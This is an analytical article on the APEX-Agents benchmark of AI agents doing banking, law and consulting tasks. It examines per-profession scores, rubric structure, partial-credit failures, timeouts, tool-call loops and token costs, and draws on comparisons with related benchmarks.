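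Data protection authorities read the Article 49 exceptions narrowly, so a model that relies on general knowledge of the GDPR and never opens the policy might well be misled into answering no. The task is only to judge whether Northstar can reasonably take this position, which does not require certainty.

An agent could also simply guess "yes". This matters when interpreting the results of the two open models, which scored about 8% in law, higher than they did in banking or consulting.

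Guessing alone could raise a model's law score from 2% to 8% if about 20 of the 160 law tasks needed only a correct yes or no and half the guesses were right. That many is conceivable, but law rubrics average 4.57 criteria, so most of the tasks must require more than a yes or no.

Another law task, published in Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, shows what the extra criteria can require. The agent writes a memo comparing the maximum liability of two companies, Star Tankers International and Cooper/Jeffries Energy Corporation, under the US Oil Pollution Act. The agent needs a claim summary, the relevant law and a survey of the ship. An agent might guess the correct conclusion, that the two companies' liability is equal, but the rubric also requires the exact figure for each company, which is $56,709,300 for Star Tankers.

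That figure equals $1,900 times 29,847. The Act's text sets a limit of $1,900 per gross ton for large double-hulled tankers, so the ship's size in the survey is presumably 29,847 gross tons. The US Coast Guard has since raised the limit for inflation, so an agent that used a newer rate from memory would get a larger figure and fail.

A better explanation for the open models' law scores may be that language models handle legal text more easily than financial calculation. On an earlier test that did not involve agents, the top scores were 77.9% in law, 64% in consulting and 63.0% in banking (Mercor, 2025). GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking also scored highest in law and lowest in banking on APEX-Agents.

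Most of the closed models did best in banking instead, perhaps because their skill with code and spreadsheets makes up for the harder calculations. The comparison is rough because the earlier test gave partial credit.

GPT-OSS-120B still scores highest in law. On the revised test of September 2026, it scored 12.2% in law, 0.9% in banking and 0.0% in consulting. The new judge model gives no credit for hedging, so hedging cannot explain the law score, but guessing still might. Anyone could check this by separating the public tasks that a guess could pass from those it could not.

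Among the closed models, Google's two had the highest law scores, with 25.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's models dropped the most from banking to law. GPT-5 fell 12 points to 15.3%, and GPT-5.2 fell 8.4 points. The cause is not clear from the scores alone. By September, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best law score on the revised test.

Before that, in February 2026, GLM-4.7 briefly led in law after the AI company Applied Compute trained it on Mercor's tasks. Foody and colleagues found that the trained model used code in 98% of its runs and searched the file system in 96%. It evidently learned to find and process documents, which suggests that GLM-4.7's main obstacle was not a lack of legal knowledge.

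The size of the gain is less certain. Mercor ran the original GLM-4.7 in its usual harness and the trained version in a simpler one, so the harness may account for part of the difference.

### Three numbers for Brightpath

The most common consulting tasks involve comparing scenarios (35 tasks) or analyzing surveys and interviews (31). Others involve benchmarking a company against its competitors (26) or examining its operations (23). Another 15 cover performance against a plan, 14 cover market size and 11 cover costs and benefits. Only 5 require a strategy recommendation.

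Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* describes a task about a company called Brightpath. The agent gets data on Brightpath's customer segments and a chart of estimated market shares, and must report three figures in a short message. The data below are invented, except for the 4.8-point difference, which comes from Mercor's explanation of the rounding rule.

| What the prompt asks for | Invented data | Correct answer |
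|---|---|---|
| Revenue from small and medium-sized accounting firms if Brightpath reached its target share | Segment worth $12,000,000, target share 15% | $1,800,000 |
| Gap between target and actual share among large consulting firms, rounded down to a whole number | Target 22.5%, actual 17.7%, a difference of 4.8 points | 4 |
| Revenue gap among mid-sized IT services firms, to the nearest dollar | Segment worth $8,350,000, target share 18.0%, actual share 12.6% | $450,900 |

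The arithmetic is simple, but the agent has to match each segment with the right type of customer and read the shares exactly. If it read the last actual share as 12.5% instead of 12.6%, it would calculate a revenue gap of $459,250 and fail the task.

The second figure is easy to get wrong for a different reason. Most people would round 4.8 to 5, but the prompt explicitly says to round down, so both 5 and 4.8 are wrong. The difference probably wouldn't affect a client's market strategy, so a failure here would be more a failure to follow instructions than a lack of consulting skill.

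On its page, Mercor describes such rounding rules as one of the hardest features of the consulting tasks. It cites GPT-OSS-120B's score of 0.0% as evidence, but that score does not show which part of the work went wrong.

In January, GPT-5.2 led in consulting with 22.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 19.3%. The other four closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 12.0% and 13.2%. Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early February 2026 and completed nearly 33% of the consulting tasks, according to Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*, a digest of a Business Insider article.

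Anthropic's overall score rose from 18.4% with Opus 4.5 to 29.8% with Opus 4.6, as TechCrunch reported in *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026). Consulting accounted for more than half of the rise. If Opus 4.6 scored 33% in consulting, it averaged about 28% in banking and law, up from about 21% for Opus 4.5. On the same tasks, consulting went from the worst profession for Anthropic's leading model to one of its best.

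TechCrunch suggested that new features such as "agent swarms", in which several agents share the work, may have helped. That seems doubtful, since Mercor runs the models in its own harness rather than in Anthropic's products. Foody told Business Insider that he expected success rates close to 50% by the end of the year.

### Why consulting came last in January

Shorter rubrics may well have helped in banking, but rubric length cannot explain the consulting scores, because consulting and law tasks have nearly the same number of criteria (4.68 and 4.57 on average). Task length cannot explain them either. Law tasks take longer than consulting tasks (an estimated 2.40 hours against 1.69), so law should have come last if longer tasks were simply harder for agents.

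Differences in the files do not explain the score gap either. The worlds are about the same size in all three professions, and consulting has the fewest tasks that require the agent to produce a file. Foody told TechCrunch that the models struggled most with tracking down information in different places. This could lower consulting scores more if consulting tasks drew on more sources, but Vidgen and colleagues do not report how many sources each task needs.

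The way Mercor drafted the tasks fits the scores better. If writers did more to make their consulting drafts hard for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, those three models should have scored especially low in consulting compared with models the writers could not use.

| Average Pass@1 | Banking | Law | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 27.0% | 22.4% | 21.0% |
| The three drafting models | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
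| Difference | 4.4 points | 2.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 17.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The three drafting models, which the task writers had at hand as they worked, fell further behind in consulting. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same in law and consulting, so much of the gap between the two professions comes from the three drafting models. The jump by Claude Opus 4.6 also fits this explanation, since the writers didn't design the tasks to defeat that model.

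The drafting process probably explains some of the low consulting scores, but not all of them. Grok 4 was not used in drafting, yet it scored 4.5 points lower in consulting than in law. GPT-5.2 may also simply be good at consulting, and five models provide little evidence of any pattern.

The gap may also be weak evidence about the professions themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found it unclear how far the hardening had made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. If the consulting tasks are unrepresentative, they could make consulting look harder for AI than it is.

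The three sample tasks suggest another possible cause, that consulting questions are more open-ended. In the banking sample, the agent calculates the present value of payments to shareholders if a company becomes a real estate investment trust, a calculation for which finance has standard methods. In the law sample, it decides whether the data exposed in a breach are personal data under the GDPR, which defines the term.

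In the consulting sample task, the agent must identify which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training program. "Most ready" has no standard definition. Suppose employees have ratings out of 5 for computer skills and for motivation. One analyst might select everyone with at least 4 on both ratings, and another everyone whose average is at least 4. An employee with a 5 and a 3 would appear only on the second list. Either list could be reasonable, but only one would match the rubric, so the agent would need to find out from the files which rule the project uses.

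The revised test gives this idea some support. Bennett and colleagues added missing details to the worlds' files so that each task would have one correct answer. Mercor's dataset page, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, now lists input files for 31 of 80 consulting tasks and 28 of 80 law tasks, but only 4 banking tasks. Some of those files may contain the clarifications, though the page does not say so. Consulting has since become the highest-scoring profession.

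But Mercor also dropped half the tasks in each profession and changed the judge model, and the top models are new. Opus 4.6 had done well in consulting before any tasks changed, so a model could score higher without clearer prompts. Running the January models on the revised tasks would help separate these causes. One of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, went from 3.5% to 0.0% in consulting, so the revision at least did not make the tasks easy for a weak agent.

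### Law drops when every criterion counts

On the revised test, the order of the professions depends on the metric. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was among the top three models in all three professions in September 2026, which makes it a good model to compare across them:

| Claude Opus 5.5 | Banking | Law | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 73.7% | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| Pass@1 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 80.0% |
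| Difference | 4.4 points | 14.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Criteria per task | 2.95 | 4.65 | 4.34 |

(Mercor's banking and law pages still mention 160 tasks per profession, the number in the original test. But the three Pass@1 scores average exactly 73.5%, which is the overall score that Mercor listed for Opus 5.5 on the revised test, so they must come from the 80 tasks per profession of version 1.1.)

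Opus 5.5 had its highest mean score in law, but its Pass@1 there was nearly 9 points lower than in consulting. The small difference in rubric length does not explain this gap. If the model met each criterion independently, its Pass@1 would be about 49% in both professions, given their average rubric lengths.

The likely reason is that consulting criteria tend to be met or missed together. In the Brightpath task, an agent that reads the chart and the segments correctly has most of what it needs to get all three figures right. A legal memo may require the agent to identify the right clause, apply an exception and name the party at risk, and the agent can do two of these correctly but miss the third. That memo would raise the mean score but not Pass@1.

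The other leading models show the same pattern in law. The five with the highest Pass@1 in law had mean scores 13.5 to 15.5 points above their Pass@1. The difference was 4.7 to 10.6 points for the top five in consulting and 4.2 to 5.8 points for the top five in banking, where the rubrics are shorter.

Some of the near misses in law may be grading errors by the judge model, since a conclusion in prose is easier to misgrade than a dollar amount. Bennett and colleagues report the judge model's error rate only for the three professions combined.

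The January paper breaks down only Pass@1 by profession, so it is unclear whether law answers were also partly right more often than consulting answers in January. If they were, the Pass@1 scores understated how much better the agents did in law than in consulting.

The best Pass@1 scores have risen steeply since then, though the January figures come from the original 160 tasks per profession and the later ones from the 80 revised tasks:

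| Profession | January 2026, original test | September 2026, version 1.1 | November 2026, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, 27.3% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 86.9% |
| Corporate law | Gemini 3 Flash, 25.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 73.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, 76.7% |
| Management consulting | GPT-5.2, 22.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 80.0% | Gemini 4 Neon, 95.3% |

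Mercor does not label the metric for the November scores, but they are almost certainly Pass@1. GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 88.9% in law in September, so it would still rank first if the list used mean scores.

Between September and November, the best score rose by more than 15 points in both banking and consulting. In law it rose by 3.3 points, which is fewer than three of the 80 tasks and could easily be chance. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 84.2%. It scored 86.9% in banking and 91.9% in consulting, which implies a score of only about 74% in law.

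## Runs that met none or only some of the criteria

For every run that did not pass, Vidgen and colleagues recorded whether the agent timed out, met none of the criteria or met some of them. Each row below covers one model's 3,840 runs, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Passed | Met some criteria | Met none | Timed out | Share of failed runs that met none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
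| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 32.6% | 40.3% | 3.2% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 2.7% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 35.1% | 46.4% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 34.9% | 46.6% | 0.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 33.7% | 46.9% | 1.1% | 57% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 34.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 26.6% | 62.2% | 6.5% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 19.1% | 47.1% | 29.8% | 49% |

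Gemini 3 Flash failed about 2,920 of its runs. It met no criterion in 53% of those failures, met some in 43% and timed out in 4%. (Kimi K2 Thinking has the lowest figure in the last column only because so many of its runs timed out.)

The TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted said that the vast majority of the time, the model gave "a wrong answer or no answer at all". That is fair if any missing or wrong part makes an answer wrong, since even Flash failed 76% of the time. But about a third of Flash's runs got part of the task right. It is also unclear how often a model gave no answer. Timeouts are one case, but an agent that reported that it could not find the files would also score zero, as would one that gave a confident wrong figure.

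Most runs that met only some of the criteria fell well short of passing. Flash's mean score was 39.5%, of which 24.0 points came from runs that passed. If timeouts earned nothing, the other 15.5 points came from the 32.6% of runs that met some but not all criteria, so those runs met just under half of their criteria on average. For the other closed models, the average was between 43% and 47%.

Vidgen and colleagues call such outputs partially useful, but their usefulness depends on which parts are right. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later Mercor benchmark for bookkeeping, includes a run in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 checked a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients. The agent confirmed that the totals matched, found a small labeling error and met 11 of 24 criteria. It missed the error that the task was built around, so anyone who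 relied on its answer would have left the books wrong. The firm had booked $23,500 in attorney fees as its own expense instead of as money to recover from a client.

Among the six closed models, the share of partly correct runs hardly varied, while the share that met none of the criteria and scored zero ranged from 40.3% to 50.5%. Flash's pass rate was 8.8 percentage points higher than Grok 4's, and its share of zeros was 10.2 points lower. Flash may have passed some of the tasks on which Grok 4 scored zero, or it may have partly solved those and passed about as many others that Grok 4 only partly solved.

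### One misread line, scored three ways

An agent can score zero by getting everything wrong or by making one small mistake. On the 92 tasks with a single criterion, an answer either passes or scores zero, however close it is. Another 79 tasks have two criteria, and one mistake can easily make an answer fail both.

In the Kenvue task, for example, the invented figures used earlier give a correct ratio of 28.00 ($21.00 divided by $0.75). An agent that mistakenly uses basic earnings of $0.76 answers 27.63. The table shows how the same mistake would score if the prompt asked for a little more, with an invented market price of $17.50.

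| What the prompt asks for | Correct answer | Agent's answer | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio | 28.00 | 27.63 | 0 of 1 |
| The ratio and the earnings used | 28.00, $0.75 | 27.63, $0.76 | 0 of 2 |
| The ratio, the implied price and its premium over the market price | 28.00, $21.00, 20% | 27.63, $21.00, 20% | 2 of 3 |

The agent fails all three tasks. Its mean score is zero on the first two and 67% on the third, so only the third counts as partly correct. An agent can score zero even on a long rubric, because in a task like the merger model, one wrong input can make all eight table cells wrong.

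Single-criterion tasks account for at most about half of Flash's zeros. Flash scored zero on about 1,550 runs, and it ran the 92 single-criterion tasks 736 times. Even if it failed all 736 of those runs, the other 810 or so zeros, 21% of all its runs, would be on tasks with at least two criteria. If Flash passed a quarter of its single-criterion runs, which is close to its overall rate, those tasks would account for roughly a third of its zeros.

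Longer rubrics make scores of zero less common. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026), another banking benchmark, tested GPT-5.2 and eight other models on 100 tasks that took bankers five hours on average. Its rubrics average 150 criteria, weighted by importance, so an agent almost always meets some of them and zeros are rare even when the work is unusable. GPT-5.2 earned about 56% of the available credit, well above its mean score of 38.7% on APEX-Agents, although the tasks were longer. Yet it met every criterion marked critical in only about 1% of tasks.

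### Tasks that end in a file

Agents did worse on the 58 tasks that require them to create or edit a file than on tasks that require a message. The gap was 4.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Flash, that works out to about 19.7% on file tasks and 24.6% on message tasks.

A drop of 4.9 points on 58 tasks amounts to fewer than three tasks. Judging roughly from the overall confidence intervals, chance in the selection of tasks could produce a gap of about 10 points in either direction, so none of the three drops is clearly real. The fact that all three models scored lower adds little evidence, because they did the same 58 tasks, and all three scores would fall if those tasks happened to be hard for reasons unrelated to files.

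The mix of professions does not explain the drop. Nearly half of the file tasks are in banking, where Flash had its highest score. Based on its scores in each profession, Flash should have scored about a point higher on file tasks than on message tasks.

Faulty tools or grading could partly explain these low scores. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training two open Qwen models on 1,928 tasks of the APEX-Agents type. Before the full training, engineers checked whether a model could memorize 32 tasks. It had much more trouble with tasks graded by comparing files before and after the run than with tasks graded on the final message. The grading turned out to be the cause, and the model could learn the file tasks once the engineers switched to a better comparison tool.

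They also found that the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when a call had worked, and that the PDF reader garbled tables with several columns, so an agent could calculate correctly from a wrong figure. Fixing these and other problems with the setup raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training. It is unclear which of these faults affected the January runs. Only six of the 58 tasks involve presentations, so the PowerPoint fault could not explain much of the file gap, but a fault in comparing files could affect all 58.

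Weaker agents may also struggle to build the file itself. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had 20 agents build financial spreadsheets and sorted the causes of wrong results. For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the incorrect attempts, and problems with building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the other eight, which used Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%.

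A short rubric can also miss faults in a file. In BankerToolBench, Claude Opus 4.5 typed most of the key values into its financial models as fixed numbers instead of formulas. If a banker changed the growth rate, the valuation would stay the same. That spreadsheet would still pass an APEX-Agents rubric that checked only the final values.

Lau and colleagues similarly criticize APEX-Agents because few of its banking tasks require a file and its banking rubrics are short. They work for Handshake AI, a competitor of Mercor, but Mercor's own figures support both points.

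### Mercor's explanations

In their launch post, Foody and colleagues said that many agents fail because they can't manage ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of context across the whole task. Foody told TechCrunch that models struggled most with information scattered across applications, and the trade publication TechInformed restated this as the "biggest failure mode".

Vidgen and colleagues count outcomes (timeouts, zeros and partly correct answers) but do not classify their causes. Mercor's staff could examine the runs, so their impressions are some evidence, but the published results don't show how common each cause was. The wrong file could have caused 10% of the failures or 60%.

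The score alone doesn't show why a run failed either. In the Kenvue example, an agent that answers 27.63 may be unable to distinguish basic from diluted earnings. It may have opened the wrong accounts, or found the right figure and lost it when the harness condensed the earlier part of the run. It could also have read the wrong number from a garbled PDF table. All of these runs score zero, so someone would have to read them to identify the cause.

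The design of the worlds makes some of Mercor's explanations plausible. Brand and Burnham note that the file systems are messy on purpose, with duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. An agent that opens the first valuation model it finds could easily have the wrong one.

Failures involving ambiguity are harder to blame on the agents alone, because Bennett and colleagues later had to add missing details to the files. An agent that failed in January may have missed a clue, or the files may not have contained it.

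Mercor has described one failed run in enough detail to test these explanations. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) compares the open model GLM 4.6 before and after training on 874 Mercor tasks. In the failed run, the agent had to judge whether a company's payouts to shareholders complied with the US tax rules for S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax on company profits. Payouts must generally be proportional to each owner's share of the company. In a hypothetical company with two 50% owners, paying $60,000 to one and $40,000 to the other would be a warning sign.

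The untrained model made 18 tool calls. It listed the files, read the payout schedule and the tax returns, and wrote a professional-looking memo saying the company substantially complied. It had found the right ownership and payment records but assumed they matched. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, used code to check the payments, and found that one shareholder had been overpaid in 2022 and 2024.

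The untrained model's main mistake was not checking the payment figures. It had the right files and could have compared the figures. None of the causes in the launch post quite matches this mistake. This is a single run by a weak model, though, and Mercor chose it to show the benefits of training on its data.

### Finding the data or reasoning about it

Several later studies labeled the causes of agents' errors in similar office work, but none labeled the January runs. Their findings differ on whether agents mostly fail to find the right information or mostly fail to reason correctly about it.

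The closest match is APEX-Accounting, which Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. It has 160 bookkeeping tasks in 10 simulated companies, and the agents again have to find the relevant files themselves. Benchek and colleagues had accountants read low-scoring runs, confirm that the models had erred, and help list the types of failure. A language model then labeled 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models.

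| Model | Runs labeled | Reasoning failures | Failures to gather information or follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 24 | 79% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 75% | 21% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 22 | 59% | 36% |

About 53 of the 74 failures were reasoning errors, and none came from using tools wrongly. The models usually found the right documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven cases, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it, which resembles the loss of context that Mercor described in January.

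This counts against Foody's view that finding information is the main obstacle, but only for newer models. The three models Benchek and colleagues examined were the best available to them in July 2026, and the January models may have been much worse at searching. The sample also leaves out near misses because it includes only low-scoring runs.

Classifying these failures takes judgment. In the $23,500 example, Muse Spark had the bills and the ledger but never opened the addendum that explained how to treat the fees. Benchek and colleagues attribute the failure to incomplete information. It could also be called a reasoning failure, since an agent that understood the accounting problem would have known to look for such a document.

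Other studies put more weight on finding the right data. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), which tests agents on work with large collections of related files, reports that agents struggled mainly with recalling information buried deep in the files and combining information from several of them, which is close to what Foody described. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), researchers read a sample of failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and assigned each a single main cause. The most common causes were not inspecting the spreadsheet thoroughly enough and changing the wrong cells.

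*OfficePrism* (2026) labeled every failure of its best system, which used the open model Kimi K3 and failed 101 of 420 office tasks. Wrong values or names made up 25% of the causes found in the answers, extra items 24%, missing items 24%, and formatting 4%. The agent typically picked the wrong one of two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter. These labels describe what was wrong with an answer, but they don't explain why the agent made the mistake. An agent may choose the wrong filter because it searched carelessly or because it misunderstood the question.

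OfficePrism appeared four months after APEX-Accounting and still found mostly retrieval errors, so newer models do not fully explain the disagreement. The type of work probably matters as well. *AutoBuddy* (2026) sorted the results of 4,943 simulated workplace tasks and found that the typical failure depended on both the model and the kind of task. In collaborative work, for example, agents often replied on the wrong channel or edited an existing document when asked for a new one. Error shares from bookkeeping or office databases therefore can't be used as estimates for banking, law and consulting.

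The missing frequencies would not be hard to get. Mercor has published the runs of its two trained Qwen models on the original 480 tasks, and a few professionals could label a random sample of the failures. The sample would need to include both runs that met none of the criteria and runs that met only some, and the labels would need to separate the agent's mistakes from faults in the tools.

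## Loops, wasted steps and deleted files

Kimi K2 Thinking, the lowest-scoring model, hit the 250-step limit in 29.8% of its runs, far more often than any other model. It averaged 92 steps and 1.6 million tokens per run.

Kimi K2 Thinking's average of 92 steps is misleading because timeouts account for most of it. If each timeout counts as 250 steps, the 29.8% of runs that timed out contribute 74.5 steps, about four-fifths of the average. The remaining 17.5 come from the 70.2% of runs that ended on their own, which averaged about 25 steps each, close to Gemini 3 Pro's average.

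Timeouts explain only part of Kimi K2 Thinking's low score. It passed 5.7% of the runs that ended on their own. If the runs that timed out had also finished and passed at that rate, its Pass@1 would have risen from 4.0% to 5.7%. To match Grok 4's 15.2%, it would have had to pass 38% of the runs that timed out.

The 250-step limit probably did little harm. Most of the finished runs must have been far shorter, and Vidgen and colleagues set the limit at a point where agents were typically stuck. A few of Kimi's runs may still have been making progress when Mercor's harness stopped them. Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, advertises 200 to 300 tool calls in a row on the model's launch page, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, and allowed 300 steps in its own search tests.

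### How an agent gets stuck

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result. The definition includes the result because repeating a call can be reasonable, such as checking a mailbox again when a new message may have arrived. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It searches three times without marking anything, so it gets the same server each time.

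In office work, for example, an agent might search a PDF for "diluted EPS" and find nothing because the accounts spell out "earnings per share". If it then runs the same search again, that can't succeed either, because the file hasn't changed. The agent now has almost the same text in front of it as before.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) proposes an explanation for a related problem, in which models repeat text in their reasoning. When the useful next step is hard to learn, a model spreads its probability over many alternatives, while a repetition that is easy to learn keeps its probability. If a model gives 40% to repeating itself and 6% to each of ten ways forward, it is more likely to move on than to repeat itself, but repetition is still the most likely single choice.

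The temperature setting then makes a difference. It controls how strongly a model favors its most likely options, and lower values favor them more. With the invented figures above, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raises the chance of repeating from 40% to 60%:

$$\frac{0.40^{1/0.7}}{0.40^{1/0.7} + 10 \times 0.06^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.60$$

(This treats a whole action as one choice, whereas a model really chooses token by token.)

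Mercor ran the two models that timed out most often, Kimi K2 Thinking and then GPT-OSS-120B, at a temperature of 0.7. Nearly all the tests on Kimi's launch page used 1.0. The lower temperature may have contributed to the timeouts, but these were also the two weakest models, and Grok 4 ran at 0.8 with practically no timeouts. Rerunning Kimi K2 Thinking at 1.0 would show how much temperature mattered.

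Faulty tools can also waste steps. When Mercor later trained models on similar tasks, its engineers found that some Python packages were missing, so agents used many turns finding out what they could run. For version 1.1, Bennett and colleagues scanned 26,302 runs and installed every package that turned up at least 25 times. It is unclear how many steps missing packages wasted in January. But all eight models worked in the same environment, so missing packages alone can't explain why Kimi K2 Thinking timed out more than a hundred times as often as Claude Opus 4.5.

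### The harness's remedies and their costs

Mercor's toolbelt saves tokens by letting agents add tools as they need them. If each of the 63 tool descriptions took 300 tokens, including them all would add about 19,000 tokens to every request to the model. That is more than Kimi K2 Thinking's average request contained in total.

The saving requires extra tool calls. Besides adding tools, agents inspected them about 78,000 times. Adding and inspecting tools together accounted for roughly 22% of the 1.3 million tool calls in the January runs, or nine calls per run.

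The summaries that keep long runs within the context window can also cause loops, because an agent that loses the record of an action may repeat it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At 300 points in its runs, they sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest tool call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

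Summarizing raised the share of runs with at least one loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found a similar effect by restarting agents from the same point with either the full recent history or a summary. Agents given the summary made more blocked or failed calls and did more work to recover what they had already established.

However, summaries are unlikely to be the main cause of Kimi K2 Thinking's loops. Its context window holds about 262,000 tokens, and the harness would begin summarizing at 70% of that, or about 183,000. Even if all the tokens it used had gone into the runs that timed out, the average request in those runs would have contained only about 22,000. Most of the stuck runs probably never came near the threshold, so the agent was repeating itself with its earlier calls still in view. Chen and colleagues also saw this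 with summaries switched on, when about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word.

Vidgen and colleagues describe a 250-step limit but no check for repeated calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that does check for them. Its developers had seen agents read a nonexistent file over and over, so the harness now compares each call with the 20 most recent, which catches a loop within three repetitions. It first warns the agent about the repeat, and if the agent persists, it pauses the run and asks the user.

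Such a check would have saved Mercor a lot of tokens, but it might not have raised scores much, because blocking a bad action does not supply a better one. When Chen and colleagues blocked exact repeats and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B still attempted repeats in 71.3% of tasks, and its success rate barely changed (25.3% against 25.1%).

### More steps, but not always more passes

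The table lists the models by average number of steps. One step can include several tool calls or none. The last column shows the tokens a model used for each run that passed, calculated as average tokens per run divided by the pass rate.

| Model | Steps | Tool calls | Tokens per run | Tokens written by the model | Pass@1 | Tokens per passing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 27 | 467,000 | 8,500 | 18.4% | 2.5 million |
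| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 26 | 667,000 | 16,000 | 18.4% | 3.6 million |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 632,000 | 2,500 | 15.2% | 4.2 million |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 31 | 1,011,000 | 48,000 | 18.3% | 5.5 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 45 | 1,042,000 | 33,000 | 23.0% | 4.5 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 26 | 1,635,000 | 36,000 | 4.7% | 34.8 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 55 | 5,315,000 | 49,000 | 24.0% | 22.1 million |
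| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92 | 91 | 1,620,000 | 10,000 | 4.0% | 40.5 million |

Among the closed models, the two that took the most steps also had the highest scores. The open models took more steps than most of the closed ones but scored far lower. Extra steps may help when an agent opens another file or checks a figure, but they don't help when it repeats a failed search.

Claude Opus 4.5 took the fewest steps and often made more than one tool call at a time. It timed out in only 0.2% of runs, or about eight. It passed about three-quarters as often as Gemini 3 Flash while using less than a tenth of the tokens.

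Flash used about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and scored one point higher on Pass@1. Vidgen and colleagues call Flash effective but inefficient. However, about 99% of its tokens were input from the harness, and it output hardly more tokens than GPT-5.

Input grows quickly because the harness sends the history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the total input after $n$ steps is:

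$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1{,}000 \times n(n+1)$$

That is 420,000 tokens for 20 steps and 1.64 million for 40, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input. A run of 250 steps would use about 63 million. Flash has a window of about a million tokens, so at this rate the harness would not summarize anything before the run timed out. If the 3.2% of Flash's runs that timed out were like this, they would add 2 million tokens to its average. A small number of stuck runs may therefore account for much of Flash's high average token use.

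Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, since prices differ between models and providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. The counts of written tokens may not be comparable across models either. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote only about 110 tokens per step and Grok 4 about 80, which is very little for models that reason before they act, so the counts may leave out some of their reasoning.

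### Passing and failing runs on the same task

Vidgen and colleagues first compared all passing runs with all failing ones to find out what successful runs have in common. Running code made up a smaller share of tool calls in passing runs than in failing runs (16.5% vs. 20.5%), as did inspecting tools (3.2% vs. 6.4%). Listing files made up a larger share (16.7% vs. 12.3%).

This does not show that agents should use less code. In the invented example below, every run makes the same number of tool calls.

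| Invented task | Share of calls that run code | Runs that pass | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Rebuild a valuation | 50% | 20 | 80 |

Code makes up 18% of the calls in passing runs and 42% in failing ones, but only because the harder task needs more code. Within each task, code makes up the same share of calls in passing and failing runs.

Vidgen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, limited to cases where the same agent passed a task in some runs and failed it in others. Of the 3,840 pairs of agent and task, 937 met this condition, covering 7,496 runs. The prompt, files and model are the same within each pair, so a hard task or a weak model can't explain why one run passed and another failed.

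In these pairs, passing runs took 5.95 fewer steps and made 5.66 fewer tool calls on average. They also used 0.22 more distinct tools per run and were 3 percentage points more likely to run code at least once. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that passing runs probably avoid "doom looping", the repeated use of unproductive tools.

That is plausible, but a run can also be long because it is already failing. For example, an agent that overlooks the right contract may keep searching, then give up and guess. The oversight then causes both the extra steps and the wrong answer, even if the agent never repeats a call.

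The timeouts complicate the comparison further, because they count as failures and are always long. Suppose that passing runs and failing runs that end on their own both average 30 steps. If 2.7% of the failing runs time out at 250 steps, the average for all failing runs rises by about 6 steps. Timeouts made up 4.2% of Flash's failures and 3.5% of GPT-5.2's across the whole benchmark, so they could plausibly account for the entire gap. A typical failing run might then be no longer than a typical passing one. Medians would help settle this, but Vidgen and colleagues report only averages.

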